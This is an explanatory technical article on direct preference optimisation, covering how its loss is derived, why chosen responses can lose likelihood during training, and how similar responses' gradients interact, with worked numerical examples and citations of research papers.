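# Why direct preference optimisation depends on the relative, not the absolute, likelihood of preferred responses

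## How the DPO loss works and what it leaves open

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, much as in ordinary supervised training. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo among the larger projects that adopted DPO.

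The DPO loss, the number that training reduces, depends on how much training has increased the likelihood of the better response relative to the worse one. Because of how the loss is derived, it has no separate term for how likely the better response is. The loss can therefore fall while the better response becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

### Probabilities, pairs and the reference model

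A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these, in the notation that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, use:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

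Such products are tiny, so researchers use the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of about 0.37 has a log-probability of about −100. Real values have this order of magnitude. For example, in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a small model's log-probabilities for 100 pairs of dialogue responses averaged roughly −250 early in training. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities because the sum has more negative terms.

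Before DPO, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given responses and uses no rejected ones. DPO then starts with two copies of the resulting model. It trains one and keeps the other frozen as the reference model, against which it measures every change in probability. Where Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model for a dataset, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that the reference model would resemble the source of the data.

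A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset, used in the original experiments, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two model-written responses and a human's choice between them. In other datasets the choice comes from a reward model or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that produces the behaviour, so responses sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy and all others off-policy. The original recipe samples both responses from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from other sources.

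### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

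Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance. Under this assumption, if people prefer A to B by odds of 3 to 1, and B to C by the same odds, they must prefer A to C by 9 to 1. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when real preferences break this rule, a larger model cannot remove the mismatch, even if those preferences follow a consistent order.

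The next ingredient is the objective of RLHF, which DPO takes over. The model should earn a high reward on average without moving far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model.

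This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever constant makes the total equal one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Rearranging the objective shows that optimising it is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

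It is no direct use for training, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the equation backwards, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is thus beta times its log-ratio, the amount by which the optimal model has raised its log-probability above the reference, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can calculate. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of the optimum, and asking for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, gives the loss for one pair:

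$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = g_w - g_l$$

Here $g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the chosen response's gain in log-probability over the reference model, which is negative if the response has become less likely, and $g_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The margin $m = g_w - g_l$ is how much more the chosen response has gained than the rejected one. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

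### The gradient and the two jobs of beta

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space along which the loss changes fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Each step moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term in the bracket pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up, and the second pushes the likelihood of the rejected response down. Because both terms act on the same parameters, the second can also lower the likelihood of the chosen response. The descriptions "increase" and "decrease" therefore apply to each term alone and do not guarantee the net result.

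The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights the pair. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, rises towards 1 if the model has moved the wrong way, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. The weight depends only on the margin, so once a pair is well separated, its gradient nearly vanishes, whatever the two probabilities are.

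Beta appears twice. Inside the sigmoid, it converts margins into rewards. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen response, the odds are 3 to 1 and the margin at the optimum is $\log 3$ divided by beta, which is about 1.1 when beta is 1 and 11 when beta is 0.1. The usual account of beta is therefore that a smaller value allows a larger departure from the reference for the same strength of preference.

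However, beta also multiplies the sigmoid in the gradient, so it scales the size of each step. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate with several values of beta. As beta shrank, the model's distance from the reference rose from a KL of 0.54 per token at a beta of 0.01 to a peak of 0.83 at 0.002. At the smallest values, the gradients were so weak that the model hardly moved. The experiment used plain gradient descent, which shows the effect most clearly; the adaptive optimisers common in practice partly mask it.

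He also found that the loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product, so a margin of 10 with a beta of 0.1 gives the same loss as a margin of 100 with a beta of 0.01. Published losses from runs with different betas are therefore not comparable.

### Two policies with the same loss

Take a beta of 0.1 and a pair to which the reference model gives equal log-probabilities of −100. Two training runs end in different places:

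| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −95 | −105 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Policy B | −120 | −130 | 10 | 0.313 |

Policy A has made the chosen response about 150 times likelier and the rejected response about 150 times less likely, as the name "preference optimisation" suggests. Policy B has made both less likely, the chosen one by a factor of nearly 500 million. Yet the margin is 10 for both policies, $5 - (-5)$ for A and $-20 - (-30)$ for B. Multiplied by beta, this gives a reward difference of 1, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the chosen response and a loss of $-\log 0.731$, or 0.313. The weight on the next gradient step is also the same, about 0.27. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) states that DPO "does not directly constrain" the absolute likelihoods of the two responses.

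A fall in log-probability from −100 to −120 makes a response about 500 million times less likely, but over 100 tokens it lowers the typical token probability only from 0.37 to 0.30. Any particular 100-token text already had almost no chance of appearing, so a user loses nothing when that exact wording becomes less likely. The fall matters if the parameter changes behind it also make similar good responses less likely or something bad more likely. The DPO loss on this pair doesn't measure either effect.

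### A good margin with the rejected response still ahead

In the table, both policies leave the chosen response likelier than the rejected one because the reference gave the two responses equal likelihood. Suppose instead that the reference gives the chosen response −120 and the rejected response −100, and that training moves them to −118 and −108. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected response has lost 8, so the margin is again 10 and the loss 0.313. But the rejected response is still about 22,000 times likelier than the chosen one.

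Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish reward accuracy from ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and ranking accuracy is the share in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. They also show that if the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is $c$ lower than for the rejected one, the trained model gives the two equal probability exactly when the loss reaches $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Here $c$ is 20 and the threshold is 0.127. The loss of 0.313 that looked like good progress is well above that, so the margin is positive but the chosen response is still less likely than the rejected one.

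In practice, DPO reverses few rankings. Chen and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, on Anthropic's dialogue pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a practitioner would normally stop training, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

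Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace the problem to the optimum itself. Write $\delta$ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the reward term cannot compensate, and even the ideal RLHF model assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected response. Avoiding this requires $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -(r_w - r_l)/\beta$. Yang and colleagues call the region where $\delta$ has improved on the reference but remains negative the "undesirable solution space". The example above, which started at −20 and reached −10, lies in this region. They add that the gradient weakens as $\delta$ rises towards zero. With beta at 0.1, the weight on this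 pair would fall from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 by the time the two responses were equally likely.

They found that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a common preference dataset, again with beta at 0.1. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69. Because the reward term is so small, the 45.5% is close to a plain count of the pairs in which the reference model already gave the rejected response more probability. Length will account for some of these pairs. Chen and colleagues point out that chosen responses are usually longer, and a longer response has a lower total log-probability regardless of its quality. A negative gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has bad preferences.

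The claim in the title also needs qualifying. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only where their condition holds, because elsewhere DPO pushes $\delta$ upwards without limit while RLHF settles at a negative value. But DPO pushes $\delta$ upwards without limit on any pair whose single label it treats as certain, including pairs that meet the condition. Chen and colleagues derive the same optimum for both methods when the data contain the true proportions of raters on each side, with no condition on the reference. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra of the derivation holds whatever the sign of $\delta$. Their condition is still useful for a narrower purpose, which is to determine whether the target the two methods share puts the chosen response ahead of the rejected one.

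### Why complete comparisons fix every probability and a set of pairs does not

The constant $Z(x)$ is the only part of the derivation that cancels, but losing it does no harm in the ideal case, so it would not explain policy B there. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model. The requirement that the model's probabilities sum to one determines the missing constant.

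Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, each with a reference probability of one third, and let beta be 1. Raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and are evenly split between B and C. The optimal model must then make A three times as likely as B, and B as likely as C. The only probabilities that do this and sum to one are 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C. More generally, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that for any finite list of responses, the DPO optimum exists and is unique if the sampling gives each response a positive chance of entering a comparison.

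Without the comparison between B and C, the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 still fit the data perfectly, but so do 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. In the second solution, A has fallen to less than a tenth of its reference probability, and nearly all the probability has gone to C, which no rater saw. Real preference datasets are much more like this case than the earlier one, because they often have a single pair per prompt, and almost all possible responses are outside that pair.

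Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, named this problem likelihood underdetermination. As with policies A and B, adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both responses leaves the loss unchanged. To find the cause, they split the ideal DPO loss into two parts. One part raises or lowers the likelihood of each response according to how often it is preferred. The other is a regulariser, which holds the model near the reference by comparing the log-ratios of two responses at a time. When computed over all possible pairs, the regulariser reaches its minimum only when the model equals the reference. It needs no preference labels, so it could in principle cover responses that no one has rated. Standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where a shift common to both responses does not change it. Researchers have tried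 several changes to the loss as a remedy, including restoring the missing part of the regulariser.

A second difficulty comes from the labels. When a pair has only one vote, the chosen response is preferred 100% of the time in the data, which under Bradley-Terry implies an infinite difference in reward. Fisch and colleagues analyse the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero, provided the chosen ones keep some probability above zero, however small. The minimisers therefore include models that give almost no probability to any chosen response and nearly all of it to text outside the training set. Beta can slow the approach to these solutions but does not prevent it.

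This result describes what the loss permits, not what a given run will do, because real networks cannot set each probability separately and training stops long before any limit. Fisch and colleagues argue that the setting is still closer to practice than it looks, since models have billions of parameters and datasets have only one or a few votes per pair. By contrast, they prove that a related loss, which matches known reward differences, has exactly the RLHF optimum as its minimum when it is taken over all pairs of possible responses. Collecting more votes per pair would prevent the infinite margins in DPO but would still leave the probabilities underdetermined, as in the toy example, where the odds were only 3 to 1 and the probabilities could still change.

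### The gap in likelihood and the gap in quality

People who describe DPO as learning from "relative" preferences may mean a gap in likelihood or a gap in quality. The likelihood gap is the margin. Its role follows from the loss by algebra, so no experiment is needed to show that policies A and B score the same. The quality gap is how much better a person or a capable judge would rate the chosen response than the rejected one. It is a property of the data that does not appear in the formula, and a label records only which response won. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) treats this gap as missing information and supplies the model with a "rating gap" for each pair. According to its abstract, without this information it is unclear whether a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is a good or a bad sign.

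Suppose one pair contains an excellent answer and a good one, and another contains a poor answer and a dreadful one. If the log-probabilities match, the two pairs have identical losses and weights. The absolute quality of the chosen response may still matter, because the gradient contains $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which depends on the words of that response, and what the model learns from them may carry over to other prompts. But poor chosen responses do not necessarily make a model worse. The model might learn a direction of improvement from the contrast with a dreadful answer, and improve even beyond the poor one.

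Wills and colleagues stress that a model can shift every ratio in the preferred direction without writing better responses. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy during training alongside win rate, the share of prompts on which an LLM judge prefers the model's own new response to a baseline's. Both rose while the model stayed close to the reference, but further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. A better score on the training pairs therefore can't show whether DPO depends on good chosen responses or on a wide quality gap. Testing that means changing one of them while holding the other fixed.

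## Summarisation training: why chosen responses become less likely on average

The DPO loss allows the chosen response to become less likely but does not require it, so the loss alone does not explain why researchers kept seeing this happen. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gave an early explanation, arguing that when developers first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses, we should expect the average log-probability of those responses to fall during DPO, even if training goes well.

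### Why the average cannot rise

The argument concerns the log-ratio, the change in a response's log-probability since the start of DPO. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, it equals minus a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

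This is the negative of the divergence. The average log-ratio therefore starts at zero, when the trained and reference models are identical, and is negative whenever they differ. It can rise and fall during training, but it can never exceed zero.

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective uses the divergence in the other direction, which averages the log-ratio over the trained model's own responses, and this average is positive. The same training run therefore raises, on average, the likelihood of responses the trained model now tends to write, while lowering the likelihood of those the reference model tended to write.

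Preferences have played no part so far. SFT supplies the connection to the chosen responses. If SFT on the chosen responses gives the reference model the same distribution as those responses, an average over one is an average over the other, and

$$\mathbb{E}[g_w] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

where $g_w$ is again the chosen response's gain in log-probability. Researchers usually plot beta times this gain, which they call the implicit reward. Because beta is positive, the sign is the same.

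The definition of SFT leads to a similar conclusion. SFT on the chosen responses adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the responses' average log-probability. If it reached that maximum, any later change to the parameters, including by DPO, could only lower the average. In practice, SFT stops short of the maximum, so later training could still raise the average somewhat.

### An example with three responses

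Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chosen responses follow the same distribution. DPO then changes the trained model's probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Trained model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Log-ratio | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.69 |

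Weighting each log-ratio by how often the response appears among the chosen ones gives

$$0.5(0.336) + 0.3(-0.405) + 0.2(-0.693) \approx -0.09$$

The average log probability has fallen even though the most common chosen response has become more likely. The first response gains as much probability as the other two lose, but the change in log probability depends on the proportional change. Halving the third response's probability subtracts 0.69, while raising the first response's from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 0.34.

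This change could be what the developers wanted. With beta at 1, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is the RLHF optimum if raters prefer the first response to the second by odds of 2.1 to 1 and the second to the third by 4 to 3. A training run that reached this target would still lower the average. Under these conditions, the average stays at zero only if the model doesn't change.

Real log-probabilities fall by much more than 0.09 because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.05 per token would lower the log-probability of a 50-token summary by 2.5 and make that exact summary about 12 times less likely.

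### Runs with and without prior fine-tuning

*From r to Q* compares this prediction with training curves for Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between pairs of summaries. With SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero, which means they remained more likely than at the start.

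The KL argument explains this difference. A model with no SFT on summaries gives most of its probability to other kinds of text. Its own typical responses must still become less likely on average as it changes, but they are not in the dataset, so the plots don't show this decline. The chosen summaries can take up some of the probability those responses lose. The comparison covers one model and one dataset and measures only likelihoods, so it gives no reason to skip SFT.

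The second experiment used a robotics task called bin-picking and a different training method, contrastive preference learning (CPL). Here too, implicit rewards fell after SFT and rose without it. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced CPL for tasks that involve a sequence of actions and tested it on simulated robot arms, using pairs of 64-step segments of behaviour. The synthetic preference labels came from a model that had learned to succeed every time. The CPL loss compares the log-probabilities of the actions in the two segments, and Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL.

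Bin-picking is weaker evidence about DPO than the summarisation runs, for two reasons. First, the basic CPL loss has no reference model, so a rising implicit reward means only that the recorded actions have become more likely. Second, the version of the loss that worked best for Hejna and colleagues gives the rejected segment less weight than the preferred one. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments equally therefore lowers this loss, whereas it would not change the DPO loss. Log-probabilities could thus rise in a run with this version for a reason that does not apply to DPO.

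Their SFT also differed in that it used every segment in the preference dataset, including the rejected ones. Under the KL argument, the average log-likelihood over all segments should then fall, but the preferred segments could still become more likely if the rejected ones became sufficiently less likely.

### Falling likelihood and the quality of summaries

The three-response example shows that the average likelihood of chosen responses can fall while a model improves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) examined whether this happens in practice in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR dataset, using DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of beta. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. For each model, the researchers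 compared this win rate with the average fall in log-probability of chosen summaries held out from training.

As the chosen summaries became less likely, the win rate first rose and then declined. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that under the standard recipe, falling likelihoods are "not necessarily an issue for performance" and are even necessary for improvement. They are necessary because, by the KL argument, a model whose average has not moved is still the reference model. The later decline is harder to interpret, because models with a larger fall in likelihood had also moved further from the reference in other respects. The experiment therefore does not show that the lost likelihood itself made the summaries worse.

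Win rates can start to fall early in training. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, those with the loosest constraint on distance from the reference model performed best after seeing a quarter of the training data, and their win rates then fell.

### When the reference does not match the chosen responses

The step from the reference model's responses to the chosen ones holds only if the two have the same distribution. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write it with an "approximately equal" sign, and its accuracy depends on how the reference model was trained. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses for their dialogue experiments, which fits the argument well. For summarisation, the match was only rough, because their SFT model had learned from human-written summaries and the preference pairs came from a different, similarly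 trained model.

The match also fails when developers follow the original recipe exactly and sample both responses from the reference model. Chosen responses are then better than the reference model's average, because each has won a comparison. The KL argument still applies to chosen and rejected responses pooled together, so the averages of $g_w$ and $g_l$ must add up to minus twice the divergence. Since the margin is $g_w - g_l$, it follows that

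$$\mathbb{E}[g_w] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[m]$$

The chosen responses now become less likely on average only if the divergence is larger than half the average margin. In the three-response example, with the same odds between raters, the divergence is 0.092 and half the average margin is about 0.09, so the two almost cancel. The average change in log-likelihood is about −0.001 for the chosen responses and −0.18 for the rejected ones. The model has changed exactly as before, but the average for the chosen responses, which previously fell by 0.09, now hardly moves because those responses come from a different distribution.

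An average can also fail to show which responses gained probability. Suppose that raters compared only the first two responses, and that DPO moved the model to (0.52, 0.15, 0.33) instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The margin between the first two responses is nearly the same, 0.73 instead of 0.74, and the average log-ratio under the original distribution is again about −0.09. But the third response, the one raters would like least, has risen from 20% of the model's output to 33%. A developer would not notice the difference from the loss or the average chosen log-probability.

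*From r to Q* acknowledges this risk. When the reference model has learned from the chosen responses, DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", and the paper warns that this could cause overfitting. In the later scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small decision tree with three possible actions at each step. They trained a simple network on one preferred path through the tree, then applied DPO to a single pair of paths. Both paths in the pair became less likely, while some paths that were absent from the data gained substantial probability. The same happened with the two related losses, so the problem is not limited to DPO or to large language models.

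### Held-out responses before and after DPO

A fall measured on training pairs might be limited to the texts the model was trained on. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured log-probabilities on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rates different language models' answers to the same prompt. It compared Llama 3 8B after SFT with the same model after DPO.

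Before DPO, most chosen and rejected responses had log-probabilities near the top of the model's range. After DPO, far fewer did. Some lower parts of the range contained more responses than before, and the average log-probability had fallen for both chosen and rejected responses. The fall therefore extended beyond the texts in the training set.

Yang and colleagues also report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On held-out chosen responses, the DPO model had a perplexity of 19.0, which means that it gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 19. A model trained with their modified loss, which pushes the likelihood of the rejected response down less strongly, had a perplexity of 4.5. These figures compare two trained models, so they do not measure how far DPO moved the model from its starting point.

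They nevertheless show that this kind of likelihood can be only loosely related to quality. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions with answers scored by GPT-4o, the model's score rose from 5.64 after SFT to 6.51 after DPO, even though the held-out chosen responses had become less likely. The model with the much lower perplexity scored 6.44, slightly below ordinary DPO.

The KL argument does not fully account for the UltraFeedback result. The SFT stage used a separate dataset of conversations, UltraChat, so the reference model had not been trained on the chosen responses, and there was no reason to expect it to match their distribution. The average log-probability of the chosen responses could therefore have risen, but it fell. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the fall to pairs in which the two responses are very similar, since training that lowers the probability of one tends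 to lower the other's too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that chosen responses can lose probability even in models that have had no SFT.

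## One prompt and two one-word answers: how similar responses lower each other's probability

The KL argument concerns averages over many responses and depends on how the chosen responses compare with what the reference model writes. Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with a one-word chosen answer and a one-word rejected answer. The chosen word still became less likely during DPO, and in some runs words with the opposite meaning became more likely.

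### Training on a single pair of words

The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with. Razin and colleagues picked pairs of words such as Yes and No and fine-tuned three open models to answer with the chosen word, using one pass through the data. They then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. They did this ten times for each pair, with different prompts, and averaged the largest fall in the chosen word's probability.

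| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of No; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of No; yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
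| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in the table was harmless because Llama mostly moved probability between "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front, which language models treat as different tokens. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In these examples, it was catastrophic when the two words had similar meanings. For instance, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

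Other researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, or on having many training examples or many tokens per response. None of these is necessary, because displacement occurred with one training example and one-token responses, even in a model with 8 billion parameters.

The starting probabilities explain why the rejected word matters so much. If a word has a probability of 0.99, its log-probability can rise by only about 0.01, so nearly all of any increase in the margin must come from the rejected word. When the probability of Yes fell to 0.03 in Llama, its log-probability fell by about 3.5, so the log-probability of No had to fall by more than that for the loss to improve.

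### When a training step lowers the chosen response

A short calculation shows when the chosen response will fall. Write $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(\nabla_w - \nabla_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) > 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A small change in the parameters alters a log-probability by approximately the inner product of its gradient with that change. (The inner product of two vectors is large and positive when they are long and point the same way, and zero when they are at right angles.) Therefore

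$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|\nabla_w\|^2 - \langle \nabla_w, \nabla_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle \nabla_w, \nabla_l\rangle - \|\nabla_l\|^2\big)$$

The chosen response becomes less likely when the inner product exceeds $\|\nabla_w\|^2$. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a change in the margin of $C\,\|\nabla_w - \nabla_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling between the two gradients gradient entanglement. The table shows three cases, with changes in units of $C$.

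| $\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert\nabla_l\rVert^2$ | Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

In the last row the rejected response becomes more likely, which would be a problem if it were unsafe. On the TL;DR summarisation data, Yuan and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries both tended to fall with Llama-3 8B and both tended to rise with Mistral 7B.

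Similarity alone cannot produce a fall. Dividing the condition by the lengths of the two gradients shows that the chosen response falls only if

$$\cos(\nabla_w, \nabla_l) > \frac{\|\nabla_w\|}{\|\nabla_l\|}$$

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the rejected gradient must also be longer than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues report that it often is. The condition also helps explain why falls can start from such high probabilities. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, so for a preferred word at 0.99 the ratio on the right is tiny, and even slight alignment with the rejected word's gradient is enough to lower the preferred word's probability.

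Yuan and colleagues also found that, in simplified models of language data, the inner product grew as the two responses shared more tokens. But the inner product for whole responses could be large and positive even when those for individual tokens were small or negative, which suggests that some of the conflict comes from parts of the responses that do not distinguish good from bad.

The condition holds for one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Training on a dataset adds the effects of every other pair, which Razin and colleagues worked out for one-word responses. Training on a second prompt lowers the probability of the first prompt's chosen word if that word is the second prompt's rejected answer. It can also do so when neither of the second prompt's words is the first prompt's chosen word. This tends to happen if the model, when answering the first prompt, already gives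 the second prompt's chosen word a higher probability than the second prompt's rejected word.

### Why an opposite word can gain

The gradient condition determines when the chosen word's probability falls, but not which word's probability rises. To find out which, Razin and colleagues looked at the last stage of the model. The network turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

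When the chosen and rejected responses are one word each, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's. The score of every other word $z$ rises or falls according to $\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$. Subtracting the two vectors cancels what the words have in common. No and Never mostly share their negative meaning, and what remains after the subtraction can point towards Yes.

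Suppose each word's unembedding has two coordinates, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how natural it is as a plain answer. Suppose also that the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's is (−1, 2), which are invented numbers. Training on this example moves the hidden embedding by half that difference.

| Word | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
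|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | −2.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The margin has grown by 2.5, but most of the change in the model's behaviour is a shift from "No" to "Yes". "Never" is more negative than "No" in this example, so moving away from "Never" also moves the model away from negative words in general.

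The example leaves out the unembeddings, which the same training step also changes. For one-word responses, that part of the update always raises the chosen word's probability, so the probability falls only if the change in the hidden embedding outweighs this increase. The analysis also treats each hidden embedding as freely adjustable, whereas in a real model the embeddings of different texts depend on shared parameters.

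### The CHES score and its test on real data

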